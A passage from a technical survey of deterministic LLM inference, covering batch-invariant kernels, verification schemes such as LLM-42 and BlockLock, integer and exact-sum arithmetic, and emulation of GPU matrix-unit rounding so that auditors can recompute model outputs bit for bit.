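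Most of these changes do not show up in benchmark scores. At 4 bits, reuse changed the text of 45.4% of answers to 500 school mathematics problems. Only 12 answers switched between right and wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found similar rates in a newer version of vLLM, where prefix caching changed the text for 34% to 47% of prompts from the same benchmark.

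### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both major open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, now offer optional batch-invariant kernels. In September 2025, LMSYS combined these kernels in SGLang with prefix caching, chunked prefill and CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of kernels that a GPU can replay with little delay. A month later, vLLM's tracking page, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), reported basic support and listed DeepSeek-V3 and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips among the remaining work.

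Rane tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks. With the standard kernels, sending the same questions in a different order changed 29.00% of the output texts and flipped 1.72% of the grades between right and wrong. Prefix caching, chunked prefill and three forms of speculative decoding each changed about as many grades as reordering did. In batch-invariant mode, neither reordering nor any of these features changed any tokens. Storing the KV cache in FP8 still changed 3.91% of the grades, because it alters the number format and not just the order of addition.

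The mode works less reliably on some chips. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 describes an automated vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 because batch invariance did not hold. According to a follow-up report, batch invariance can also fail on chips older than the Hopper generation when vLLM uses compiled code or CUDA graphs.

Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, compared four GPUs of the Blackwell generation, using Qwen3-4B and 2,244 questions. With standard kernels and a fixed order of requests, restarting the software changed at most 0.013% of grades on three of the GPUs but 2.7% on the fourth, a consumer card. Other changes had larger effects:

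- moving to another GPU changed 3.8–5.0% of grades;
- shuffling the requests changed 3.7–4.6%;
- compiling the kernels afresh, instead of loading them from vLLM's compile cache, changed up to 4.7%.

Running a live server added more variation. Freshly started servers that handled 96 requests at once disagreed on 4.7–6.1% of grades, but the same server reproduced every text when it handled one request at a time. This points to batching as the main cause.

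In Ronan's tests of batch-invariant mode, three of the four GPUs returned identical bytes, both across repeated runs and from one GPU to another. These three share a table of tuned kernel settings in vLLM. The fourth, the data-centre chip GB300, matched none of them, and its output still depended on the state of the compile cache. So even within one chip generation, the mode gave matching results only on chips that shared kernel settings.

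### LLM-42: checking fast decoding against a replay

Gond and colleagues argue that batch-invariant kernels are too restrictive. A server has to run the slower kernels for the whole batch even if only one user needs a reproducible answer. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 required determinism. Developers also have to write and maintain a second set of kernels for each new chip.

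Their system, LLM-42, relies on the fact that most ordinary kernels always use the same order of addition for a given shape. It lets the server decode quickly in whatever batches it likes, and then checks the tokens in a pass whose shape never changes:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other requests, which gives a reproducible first token.
2. It generates the next tokens with the standard kernels, in a batch with other requests.
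3. It feeds a fixed number of these tokens through the model again in one pass and notes which token the model chooses at each position.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the choice from the check, and discards the rest.

For example, if fast decoding produced A, B, C and the check gives A, D, the server keeps A and D and continues from there. Each check yields at least one final token, so decoding always advances. The server sends tokens to the user only after the check.

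LLM-42 overwrites the cache entries from fast decoding with those from the check, because even when the tokens match, the keys and values behind them may differ in their last bits and affect later tokens. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) shows that cache entries from a pass over several tokens carry about as much rounding noise as the pass itself. Switching to one-token decoding afterwards therefore does not reproduce the result of a run that used one-token decoding throughout. In LLM-42, the checking pass defines the correct bits, so its shape becomes part of the canonical form.

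A rollback shifts the point where the next check begins, so a token may occupy the third row of the pass in one run and the tenth in another. The token's result stays bitwise identical only if it doesn't depend on the row's position. According to Gond and colleagues, cuBLAS has this property although it is not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab mentions an exception, the stream-K method, which splits the sums of different output tiles in different places.

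Checking tokens in longer windows uses the GPU more efficiently but wastes more work after a mismatch. Checking time fell from as much as 0.75 milliseconds per token in small windows to 0.05 in windows of 512 tokens, but recomputed tokens rose from 6.81% with windows of 32 tokens to 46.41% with windows of 256. LLM-42 avoids this trade-off by checking short windows from several requests in one pass, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

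In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. Even when every request required determinism, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. This advantage depends on how slow the invariant kernels are. Gond and colleagues compared LLM-42 with a version of SGLang that lost 24% to 36% of its throughput in deterministic mode. If a provider could reduce that loss to the 4% that Rane measured, LLM-42 would have little speed left to recover.

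### BlockLock: fixing the shape of the batch

Qi and colleagues also keep the standard kernels, but their method, BlockLock, needs no checking pass. It keeps the batch shape constant, so only the contents of the other requests can change. In the main version, BlockLock-Rows, the operator chooses a batch size B and sorts prompts into classes by length. Each class has a width W, a multiple of 64 tokens, and every prompt in the class gets a row padded to that width. The kernels always process B rows of W tokens, and the protected request stays in the same row.

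A second version, BlockLock-Pack, joins the prompts end to end in one long row and puts the protected request last. Filler makes up for any change in the length of the others. With two prompts and a width of 192, the row has 384 places. If the protected prompt has 192 tokens and the other has 180, the remaining 12 places hold filler. A mask prevents each prompt from attending to the others. This version then generates text only for the protected request, which suits an audit of a single answer.

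Both versions guarantee that, within a given deployment, the protected request's logits are bitwise identical whatever the other requests contain. A deployment is defined by fixed hardware, software versions, number format, permitted kernels, length classes, B and choice of version. Qi and colleagues prove the guarantee from three conditions: the request's shape and position stay fixed, every kernel returns the same bits when repeated, and the cache passes from prefill to decode unchanged. They exclude the cuDNN attention routine that gave varying results on the H100 because it fails the second condition.

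An auditor who knows the settings could thus re-run the request with meaningless text in the other rows, and would not need to see other users' prompts. (Recording the original batch size and recreating it is a related option for servers that don't control their batches.)

In tests on five models and three GPU types, changing the other requests in an ordinary padded batch left the text the same in only 52.59% of comparisons. Both versions of BlockLock gave the same text and the same 20 highest logits every time. BlockLock-Rows took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than standard vLLM on average and 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary padded batches in PyTorch. Those tests used short outputs and four requests at a time. The slowdown is greater when prompts differ greatly in length, because short ones need a lot of padding. In one such group from a code-editing workload, BlockLock-Rows took 43.5% longer than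 ordinary batching.

BlockLock's main weakness is its fixed batch size. A server that normally adds and removes requests at every step has to fill the empty rows or wait. Qi and colleagues have also not yet combined BlockLock with prefix caching, chunked prefill or mixture-of-experts models.

### Splitting a layer over several chips

Large models need several chips, and some ways of dividing the work are harmless. If each chip has a full copy of the model and handles some of the requests, only the batch size changes. If each chip runs different layers, every sum stays on one chip. Tensor parallelism, which divides the matrices inside a layer, can change the sums themselves.

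Zhang, Ding and colleagues explain how this happens. Some layers divide the weight matrix by columns, so each chip computes different outputs in full and the order of addition stays the same. The next layer divides its matrix by rows, because its inputs are already spread over the chips. If an output is the sum of 4,096 products and there are four chips, each chip adds 1,024 of them. An all-reduce operation then adds the four partial sums and gives every chip the total. With eight chips there are eight partial sums of 512 products, so the rounding changes.

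All-reduce can also make the result depend on the batch. The common ring method cuts the data into pieces and starts adding each piece on a different chip. One piece may be added in the chip order 1, 2, 3, 4 and another in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, so a token's result depends on its place in the batch. Gond and colleagues recommend either a newer method that uses NVIDIA's multicast memory operations or a tree with fixed settings, though the tree is slower than the ring.

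A fixed tree can also remove the dependence on the number of chips. The lines below show eight terms added in sequence on one chip, in sequence on two chips, and in a tree:

```
one chip:   ((((((p1 + p2) + p3) + p4) + p5) + p6) + p7) + p8
two chips:  (((p1 + p2) + p3) + p4) + (((p5 + p6) + p7) + p8)
tree:       ((p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4)) + ((p5 + p6) + (p7 + p8))
```

The tree stays the same however many chips share the work. With two chips, each computes one half, and with four, each computes one pair. The remaining additions combine results from different chips. Zhang, Ding and colleagues build their kernels this way, but each of their terms is the sum of a block of products, which a matrix unit can compute. The halving works for one, two, four or eight chips, the numbers they tested.

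They ran mathematics problems with 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. For Qwen3-8B on the AIME24 competition problems, the standard kernels produced 12 different answers per problem, and batch-invariant kernels alone produced 7.87 on average. With the batch-invariant kernels, all batch sizes gave the same answer on one GPU and a different shared answer on two, but answers varied with batch size on four and eight GPUs. The ring method would explain this, since the order of two partial sums can't affect their total. For the same reason, BlockLock's successful test on two GPUs is only weak evidence that it works on more. With the tree, all 12 combinations gave the same answer and the same probabilities.

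On four GPUs, the complete method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary bfloat16 inference. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points and the tree for another 5 to 30. The tree-based matrix product ran at 63% of the speed of cuBLAS, partly because it must store totals from several levels of the tree at once. Zhang, Ding and colleagues had not yet optimised these kernels.

### Matching the sampler and the trainer

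Reinforcement learning needs results that don't depend on the number of chips, because the sampler often spreads each layer over several chips while the trainer does not. Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems with a sampler on four GPUs and a trainer that kept each layer whole. With the tree, the two programs computed identical probabilities. The trained model solved 73% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with standard kernels.

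In November 2026, Zhang, Chai and colleagues at Google reported a similar match on the company's own accelerators, TPUs, in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*. They used 64 TPU v5p chips in eight groups, each of which divided the model's layers among its eight chips. They required the sampler's decode, a prefill pass over the finished text, and the trainer's forward pass to give identical log-probabilities. The prefill pass helps to locate errors. If its results differ from decode's, the fault lies in the serving software, and if they differ from the trainer's, the fault is a mismatch between the serving software and the trainer.

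Within a chip, the kernels add blocks of products in a fixed order and keep the total in float32. Across chips, each chip receives all the partial sums and adds them in order of chip number. The trainer reuses the sampler's kernels for its forward pass and needs separate rules only for computing gradients. The engineers also keep the sampled token IDs from one turn to the next, so every computation starts from the same tokens.

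In this design, each chip finishes its own share of a sum before the shares are combined, so dividing a layer among four chips instead of eight would generally give different bits. The canonical form therefore has to specify the number of chips per layer, which it could leave open if the design used a common tree.

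## Integer arithmetic and exact sums, where order does not matter

A floating-point canonical form has to prescribe the order of every sum, and in Google's TPU design it also has to prescribe the number of chips per layer. Integer sums don't need a prescribed order because integer addition never rounds, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) give exactly the same bits. Each chip can then add in whatever order is fastest. Developers can make the order irrelevant by running the model on integers, or by adding floating-point numbers in an accumulator wide enough to hold their exact sum.

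### An 8-bit layer with a 32-bit accumulator

Many servers already use 8-bit integers (INT8) for a model's matrix products. The software divides a group of numbers by a common scale and rounds each result to an integer between −128 and 127. It converts the weights once, in advance, and the activations while the model runs. Each output of a layer is then

y = (a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + … + aₖ·wₖ) · s · t

where the a's and w's are integers, s is the scale of the token's activations and t is the scale of the weights for that output.

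The chip adds the products in a 32-bit integer accumulator, which holds values up to 2³¹ − 1. The largest product of two 8-bit integers is (−128) · (−128) = 2¹⁴, and 2¹⁷ such products would add up to 2³¹, one more than the maximum. The accumulator can therefore always hold the sum of 2¹⁷ − 1 = 131,071 products. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) found that the weights in Qwen3-1.7B reach −128 but the activations do not, so no product exceeds 16,256 and the limit rises to 132,104. The longest sums in the models Chen tested had 12,288 products, less than a tenth of either limit.

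Within this limit, neither split-K nor atomic additions can change the total. NVIDIA's integer matrix instructions also add without rounding, so an integer canonical form can use the matrix units that ReproFuse must leave idle. On an A100, the integer instructions peak at twice the bfloat16 rate.

The form still needs a rule for overflow. If a total that exceeds the maximum wraps around to negative values, the result is wrong but the same in any order. If the total saturates, stopping at the maximum, order matters again. With a 16-bit maximum of 32,767, 30,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 gives 22,767 from left to right, while subtracting first gives 30,000. Chen notes that on x86 processors without newer instructions for 8-bit products, Intel's oneDNN library adds pairs of products in a saturating 16-bit intermediate, so the 32-bit argument does not cover those sums.

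Chen also ran pairs of kernels on sums of increasing length. With FP8 inputs and floating-point totals, the share of outputs that differed between two kernels rose from 8.2% for sums of 512 products to 52.7% for sums of 32,768. With INT8, the share stayed between 2 and 8 in a million, thousands of times smaller. The INT8 series was a single run with 18 differing outputs, too few to rule out a slow rise.

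### Rounding returns with the scales

The few INT8 differences arise after the sum, when the kernel multiplies the exact total by two floating-point scales and rounds to bfloat16. The order of these multiplications affects the result, as it does when converting quantised weights. For example, rounding each product to three significant digits gives 3.32 for (37 · 0.29) · 0.31 but 3.33 for 37 · (0.29 · 0.31).

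Chen tested the effect of changing only the INT8 kernel in vLLM, from one built with NVIDIA's CUTLASS library to one written in Triton. Each kernel reproduced its own output after a restart, but all 64 texts generated with greedy decoding differed between the two. Given identical inputs, the kernels differed in only about five output values per million, and never by more than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers.

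The order stops mattering if the weight scales are powers of two, like those of MXFP4, and the results stay in the normal range. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) first rounded the scales in a finished model to the nearest power of two. Two kernels on one GPU then agreed, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 157% because the stored integers still belonged to the old scales. Chen then converted the original weights again for the new scales. With models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the two kernels produced the same tokens for all eight prompts, and perplexity changed by only −0.28% to +0.48%. The method doesn't cover attention or normalisation, which still ran in floating point.

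Unspecified rescaling can cause large differences between devices. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one INT8 image classifier on several processors, using the same file and scales. Two devices that used the same integer kernel gave the same label for all 1,000 test images, while devices with different kernels agreed on 958 to 965. The float32 version gave the same labels on every pair tested, so the integer model was less portable even though its sums were exact. This is probably because each layer rounds its output back to 8 bits, so a tiny difference before rounding can move a value by a whole step of the 8-bit scale, whereas in float32 it would change only the last digits.

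### A model with no floating-point steps

The engine in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, called tritify, closes these gaps by using integers for everything that happens while the model runs. It stores each array as integers with a common scale m / 2ᵏ, where m and k are also integers. Three kinds of step would normally leave the integers, and each has a rule:

- Rescaling multiplies an integer by m, divides by 2ᵏ and rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero.
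- Softmax reads its exponentials from a table of integers.
- Normalisation adds the squares exactly and finds the reciprocal of the root mean square with an integer algorithm, whose relative error in tests was at most 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An integer specification still has to define how halves are rounded. With m = 5 and k = 3, the integer −4 becomes −20 / 8 = −2.5, which tritify rounds to −3. The integer transformer in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), designed for cryptographic proofs, rounds halves up and would return −2. The two programs would disagree even though neither uses floating point. The tritify paper calls the absence of floating point neither necessary nor sufficient for identical bits; the widths, the overflow behaviour, the rounding and the schedule all have to be fixed.

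Two people can also get different results if they prepare the model differently, for example by using different mathematical libraries to fill the exponential table. Chen could reconstruct an INT8 model file byte for byte only by dividing the weights by their scale in bfloat16, as the original software had done. It is safer to publish the integer weights and tables, with their hashes, than a recipe for making them.

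Once the rules are fixed, very different machines can share the work. In one tritify test, six computers in three locations, including two Raspberry Pis, split the experts of OLMoE-1B-7B between them and returned the same hash as a single machine. In another, three machines ran GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters whose integer weights take up 427 GB, more than any of them could hold in memory. The hash matched a single-machine run at each of the 46 layers. Generating the seven-token answer took 634 seconds.

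Even with exact addition, a result can depend on the batch. Tritify sets the scale of an array from its largest entry. If one request's activations reach 10 and another's in the same array reach 40, the shared scale becomes four times as coarse and the first request's numbers round differently. Tritify's output also depends on whether it processes a text all at once or token by token. A separate scale for each token solves both problems. According to the tritify paper, Barry's engine detllm works that way and produces the same hash for Qwen3-0.6B on two generations of NVIDIA GPU and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors, whatever the batch.

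### Accuracy and speed

Converting a floating-point model to integers changes it slightly, and the size of the change depends mostly on the width of the integers. Tritify uses about 19 bits per weight. On a 512-token test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, it chose the same next token as the floating-point reference at 509 positions. The converted model is 25% larger than the bfloat16 version, and a pass over the 512 tokens took 11.4 seconds on the fastest setting. The paper claims no speed advantage over floating point.

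Solberg feeds 8-bit integers into the matrix products and keeps 24 bits for activations between them. The scales are powers of two and stay constant along each sum, so the chip can add the products without adjusting them first. The integer model picked the same greedy token as the bfloat16 model at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. About a third of the loss came from using 8 bits for the numbers that attention compares. On two Qwen3 models of about 30 billion parameters, scores on a general-knowledge test and on school mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the original. A provider could therefore offer the integer model as a usable product, but could not use it to check texts that the bfloat16 model generated.

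The narrowest integer type that fits is also the most efficient, but early engines often use wider ones. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a canonical runtime that stores many numbers as 64-bit integers. At that width, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 56 GB for its weights alone. A pass over 512 tokens with the much smaller TinyLlama took 26 seconds on a GPU. Storing each number at the width it needs would cut memory use by a factor of four to eight.

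Even 8-bit arithmetic is fast only on suitable hardware. In Shin's measurements, the classifier ran about twice as fast in INT8 as in float32 on two ARM processors with instructions for 8-bit dot products. On an ARM and an x86 processor without them, INT8 took 1.65 to 1.76 times as long as float32. The tiny character-level language model int-llm instead uses 64-bit fixed-point numbers throughout, and produces the same bytes on x86 servers and 32-bit microcontrollers.

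### Does trustworthy AI require identical bits?

*On the Foundations of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Dunham, 2026) reports no hash mismatches in 82 tests of an integer engine across ARM and x86 processors, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists the engine's speed as 76 milliseconds per token on Llama-2-7B-Chat, or about 13 tokens per second. It also lists a perplexity of 144 on Wikipedia text, without naming the model. The figure could come from a much smaller model, but if it comes from one with 7 billion parameters, which would normally score below 10, the conversion to integers made the model much worse.

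Dunham argues that platform-deterministic inference, which produces the same bits on every platform, is necessary and sufficient for trustworthy AI. One supporting theorem gives the probability that verification fails as 1 − 2^(−H), where H is called trust entropy. This follows if 2^(−H) is the probability that two honest runs agree. For example, if they agree a quarter of the time, H is 2 and verification fails three quarters of the time. With determinism, H is 0 and honest runs always match. A second result is that a verifier of deterministic inference only has to compare two hashes, which takes constant time, while without determinism it would have to decide whether an output belongs to a large set of legitimate ones.

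Both results concern only verification, and they do not cover most of the work it requires. Somebody has to produce the second hash, usually by running the model again. A match shows that two parties computed the same function, but it may be the wrong function if both used the same faulty program.

Determinism is not sufficient for trust in the ordinary sense. A loan-scoring model can reject the same qualified applicants on every processor, with matching hashes. Most of the properties that Dunham says depend on determinism, which include fairness and safety, do not require it either. For example, an auditor can measure a model's approval rates for different groups even if rounding changes a few decisions in ten thousand. A verifier can check a hash if it can reproduce the original bits by any means, such as Cankaya's emulator.

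ReproFuse's matrix products use only IEEE 754 operations in a fixed order, and they matched on three GPUs. This is evidence against Dunham's further claim that IEEE 754 arithmetic fundamentally violates the requirement. The defensible part of the thesis is that comparing hashes is a simple check with no false alarms if honest machines always return identical bits.

### Exact sums of floating-point numbers

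A program can also keep floating-point inputs and make only their addition exact. The Rust library bitrep adds float64 numbers in a single 2,176-bit integer. The integer is in units of 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, the smallest positive float64 number, and every finite float64 number is a whole multiple of that unit. The largest is just under 2¹⁰²⁴, so 1,024 + 1,074 = 2,098 bits can hold the magnitude of any of them. Another 63 bits leave room for 2⁶³ additions and one bit holds the sign, which makes 2,162 bits, or 2,176 when rounded up to a multiple of 64.

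The program rounds once, when it reads out the total. After adding 2²⁴, 1, 1 and 1 in any order, the accumulator holds exactly 16,777,219, which rounds to 16,777,220 in float32. Several machines can each add some of the numbers and merge their accumulators in any order, with the same result. A canonical form then needs rules only for special cases such as infinities and negative zero, and, as with correctly rounded functions, it doesn't have to prescribe an algorithm.

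Dot products take more work because the product of two float64 numbers usually has too many digits to fit in one float64. bitrep calculates the rounded product p, uses a fused multiply-add to find the rounding error a·b − p, and adds both to the accumulator. It reports an error if a product is too large or too small for this split to be exact.

Demmel and Nguyen's method, known as pre-rounding, needs far less memory. Revol and Théveny describe it as cutting the numbers into vertical slices. Imagine the numbers written one below the other with their points aligned. The program

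- finds the largest magnitude and chooses a coarse unit that suits it;
- splits every number into a multiple of this unit and a remainder;
- adds the multiples, which are so coarse that ordinary floating-point addition is exact;
- repeats the process on the remainders with a finer unit, as many times as required;
- adds the slice totals in a fixed order.

For the four numbers above, a unit of 4 works in float32. The first slice contains 2²⁴, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 2²⁴. The second contains the remainders 0, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3. Adding the two totals gives 16,777,219, which rounds to 16,777,220. With only one slice, the result would be 16,777,216, which is equally reproducible but less accurate. The canonical form should therefore specify the number of slices and the units. *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs* (2018), a study of sums in databases, found that two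 slices are about as accurate as ordinary addition and more than two are much more accurate, but the error bound for a single slice can be surprisingly large.

### Why deep-learning libraries fix the order instead

Exact sums should be compared with sums in a fixed order, which add little or no running time. Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed sums of about four million float64 numbers on GPUs. On NVIDIA's V100, a fixed-order method came within 0.2% of the speed of the fastest method with atomic additions, and on the GH200 the gap was at most 7.8%. On an AMD MI250X, a fixed-order method was the fastest.

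According to bitrep's documentation, an exact sum takes roughly ten times as long as a simple loop. The library also has a faster mode, based on a technique from *Fast exact summation using small and large superaccumulators* (2015). Xie and colleagues considered order-independent sums for RepDL and rejected them as "too inefficient for deep learning tasks", but gave no timings. The tenfold figure doesn't establish the slowdown on GPUs, because it is relative to a plain loop on a CPU core.

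Memory is a better reason to expect exact sums to be difficult in matrix products. An exact sum of bfloat16 products needs 522 bits for the range alone, or about 68 bytes with a sign and some headroom, whereas a float32 total needs 4. A tile of 128 × 128 outputs would need 1.1 MB of accumulators, but one A100 multiprocessor has only 256 KB of registers. Slices need less space but require several additions per product. Neither method can use the floating-point matrix units in the ordinary way, because those units round internally.

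Exact sums are more practical with smaller formats, because the accumulator's width depends mainly on the range of the inputs. Products of FP8 E4M3 numbers span only 36 bits, so a 64-bit integer can hold the exact sum of more than 100 million of them. FP4 values are all multiples of 0.5, so doubling them gives integers no larger than 12 in magnitude. INT8 matrix units can multiply and add these integers without rounding, as long as the block scales are kept outside the sum.

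## Reproducing the arithmetic of matrix units by emulation

Integer sums are the same in any order, but most language models still run in 16-bit or 8-bit floating point, where matrix units round by built-in rules that software can't change. A canonical form that covers several kinds of chip therefore leaves these units unused, as ReproFuse does. Alternatively, the provider can compute as usual, with no canonical form, and record the conditions. An auditor then recomputes the same bits elsewhere by emulating the chip's arithmetic.

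### Sums fixed in silicon

A matrix-unit instruction takes two small matrices and a block of running totals, and returns the updated totals. The kernel specifies the instruction and the order of the input data. The circuits determine the rest, including how many products they add before rounding, how many digits they keep and how they round.

No standard settles these points. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) notes that IEEE 754 leaves reductions to the implementer. Manufacturers also depart from the standard's rules for single operations. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) explains that rounding after every multiplication and addition takes relatively expensive circuitry, and that AI workloads tend to tolerate the errors from skipping it. Manufacturers seldom document what their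 circuits do instead.

Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) conclude in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that software cannot make small matrix products match across devices. Some wide formats are exceptions. The A100's and H100's matrix units carry out a sequence of fused multiply-adds (FMAs) with float64 inputs, and AMD's units do the same with float32 inputs on all three generations tested. A canonical form that prescribes sequential FMA could use these units' matrix instructions, but language models rarely run in such wide formats.

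### The A100's rule, step by step

Khattak and Mikaitis worked out how the A100 adds products of FP16 or bfloat16 numbers to a float32 total:

1. The unit multiplies eight pairs of numbers exactly. It multiplies the significands and adds the exponents but doesn't shift the result into standard form, so 1.5 · 1.5 stays 2.25 instead of becoming 1.125 · 2.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the running total.
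3. It shifts all nine numbers to that exponent in a window of 26 bits, with 2 bits before the binary point and 24 after it. It cuts off any digits beyond the window without rounding.
4. It adds the nine numbers as integers. The sum can need 4 more bits, so the adder must be 30 bits wide.
5. It converts the sum to float32 and again cuts off the surplus digits.

A common instruction covers 16 products, so the unit goes through these steps twice. The total from the first eight products becomes the running total for the last eight.

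The four numbers from the earlier example, 2²⁴, 1, 1 and 1, can be written as products, with 2²⁴ = 4,096 · 4,096. The largest exponent is 24, so the last bit of the window is worth 1 and step 3 keeps all four numbers. Their sum is 16,777,219, which step 5 truncates to 16,777,218. If the three products equal to 1 had been 0.5 instead, step 3 would have removed them.

The order of the products within a block of eight doesn't matter, because the unit adds them as integers. The order of the blocks does matter, because the running total helps determine where the window lies.

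The result can even depend on which factors gave a product of the same value. Khattak and Mikaitis added 2⁻²³, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴ to a product of 2.25. When the product was 1.5 · 1.5, the A100 returned 2.25 + 2⁻²². When it was 1 · 2.25, it returned 2.25. In standard form, 2.25 has a higher exponent than the raw product of 1.5 and 1.5, so the window moved by one place and lost the two smallest terms.

### Six chips, six sets of answers

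Other chips follow the same general procedure with different parameters, or use a different method. NVIDIA's V100 adds four products at a time and keeps 23 bits after the binary point, while the H100 adds 16 in a single stage and keeps 25.

AMD changed its design with each generation. According to Khattak and colleagues, the MI100 adds four FP16 products and the running total exactly, then rounds once to the nearest float32 number. The MI250 rounds each product to float32, adds the products in pairs and rounds after every addition. It also replaces subnormals with zero. The MI300X adds eight products in a window, much as the A100 does, but adds the running total afterwards, rounding down (towards minus infinity) when it aligns the total with the sum of the products.

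The table applies these rules to three sums of FP16 products. The first is the four-number sum above. The second adds four products of 0.5 to a running total of 2²⁴. The third, from *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds 2,048 · 2,048 and −2,048 · 2,048 to a running total of −0.000001.

| Chip | 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 + 1 | 2²⁴ + four halves | −0.000001 + 2,048² − 2,048² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 16,777,219 | 16,777,218 | −0.000001 |
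| NVIDIA V100 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 0 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,216 | 0 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 | 0 |
| AMD MI100 | 16,777,220 | 16,777,218 | −0.000001 |
| AMD MI250 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 | −0.000001 |
| AMD MI300X | 16,777,220 | 16,777,218 | −0.25 |

No two chips agree on all three sums. The MI300X gives −0.25 because the large products make the last bit of the window worth 0.25, and rounding down turns any tiny negative total into −0.25. AMD avoided this in the same chip's FP8 instructions by cutting off very small totals instead of rounding them down.

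With FP8 inputs, the H100 and L40S keep only 13 bits after the point. Xie, Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's developers traced a loss of training accuracy to this limit and moved part of the addition to the ordinary cores. NVIDIA went back to 25 bits in its next generation, Blackwell. The H100 also has an older instruction that converts FP8 inputs to FP16 and then follows the FP16 rule, so two FP8 kernels on one H100 can give different results.

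Khattak and Mikaitis found that, for 16-bit inputs and TF32, the L40S uses the same arithmetic as the A100, and the B200 uses the same arithmetic as the H100. This explains why the A100 and L40S agreed in Cooper and colleagues' TF32 experiment while the H100 did not. A canonical form could therefore use matrix units within one such family. It could not cover both families, because even if a kernel copied the A100's grouping by giving the H100 eight products and eight zeros at a time, the H100 would still keep one more bit.

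### Models of a single matrix unit

An auditor who treats the hardware's own result as the reference needs a program that returns the same bits as the chip. Three research groups have published such programs for matrix units. They tested the hardware with inputs designed to reveal one property at a time, wrote a model, and compared its results with the chip's on random inputs.

The models differ in coverage. Khattak and Mikaitis modelled eleven NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 of 2017 to the Blackwell generation, and Khattak and colleagues later added three from AMD. MMA-Sim, a program of about 2,800 lines of Python by Xie, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, covers seven NVIDIA and two AMD designs. It also handles the newest 4-bit formats, for which the unit adds groups of 16 products exactly, multiplies each group's sum by its scale factors, and keeps 35 bits after the binary point when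 it combines the groups. MMA-Sim matched the hardware on over a million random inputs per instruction, except for some bits inside NaNs. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) covers three NVIDIA generations and matched the hardware on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices.

The random comparisons were essential. Khattak and Mikaitis first built models from designed tests alone. Their V100 model was wrong on 22.5% of random FP16 inputs and their A100 model on 15.5%, because none of the tests checked for products left in non-standard form. Models based on two earlier studies were wrong on 55.4% and 45% of the inputs for the V100. Valpey et al. (2025) had also found mistakes in earlier descriptions. After the correction, a user's report on GitHub revealed that the models still failed on some extremely small numbers.

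The final versions matched in every test, but a sum of 16 FP8 products has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, too many to test them all. Written descriptions can also be less reliable than the programs. The MMA-Sim paper states that the MI300X keeps 31 bits in one alignment step, but Khattak and colleagues measured 32, which is the number MMA-Sim's code uses.

Badash and colleagues' emulator took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. An A100 running at its peak bfloat16 rate would take about 0.44 milliseconds, so emulation was roughly 100,000 times slower. The researchers had not optimised their program, and they argue that an auditor can accept a slow check because each computation needs checking only once.

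They also say that the auditor only needs to know which GPU ran the computation. That was enough in their tests because they wrote the kernels themselves and knew the order in which each kernel supplied its data. For a commercial library, the auditor also needs the rules that set this order, such as those Yang and colleagues recovered from cuBLAS. Khattak and Mikaitis say their software doesn't try to match any of NVIDIA's matrix-product kernels.

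### Does ordinary inference software repeat itself?

A result can be recomputed bit for bit only if the original computation would give the same result when run again. In experiments published in June 2026, Cankaya tested whether this holds for unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library for running models. Both ran on rented NVIDIA GPUs with no determinism settings switched on. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. In the decode tests, Cankaya made every run process the same tokens, so that one differing token could not make the rest of the runs diverge. Cankaya compared the runs' log-probabilities and, in Transformers, the model's internal values.

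Repeated runs were bitwise identical for nearly all models, including mixture-of-experts models with contexts of about 120,000 tokens, when the kind of GPU, software, weight format, batch size and division of the model over chips stayed the same. The exceptions were the compressed Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Cankaya traced the differences in both to atomic additions in kernels that convert integer weights back to floating point, and found no other source of true nondeterminism. Other software can still give different results between runs, as the cuDNN attention routine did in Qi and colleagues' test on an H100.

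Cankaya then changed one condition at a time:

- Placing different layers on one, two or four GPUs had no effect.
- On the A100, moving from version 12.8 of NVIDIA's CUDA software to 12.9 had no effect, while moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed internal values by 1% to 5%.
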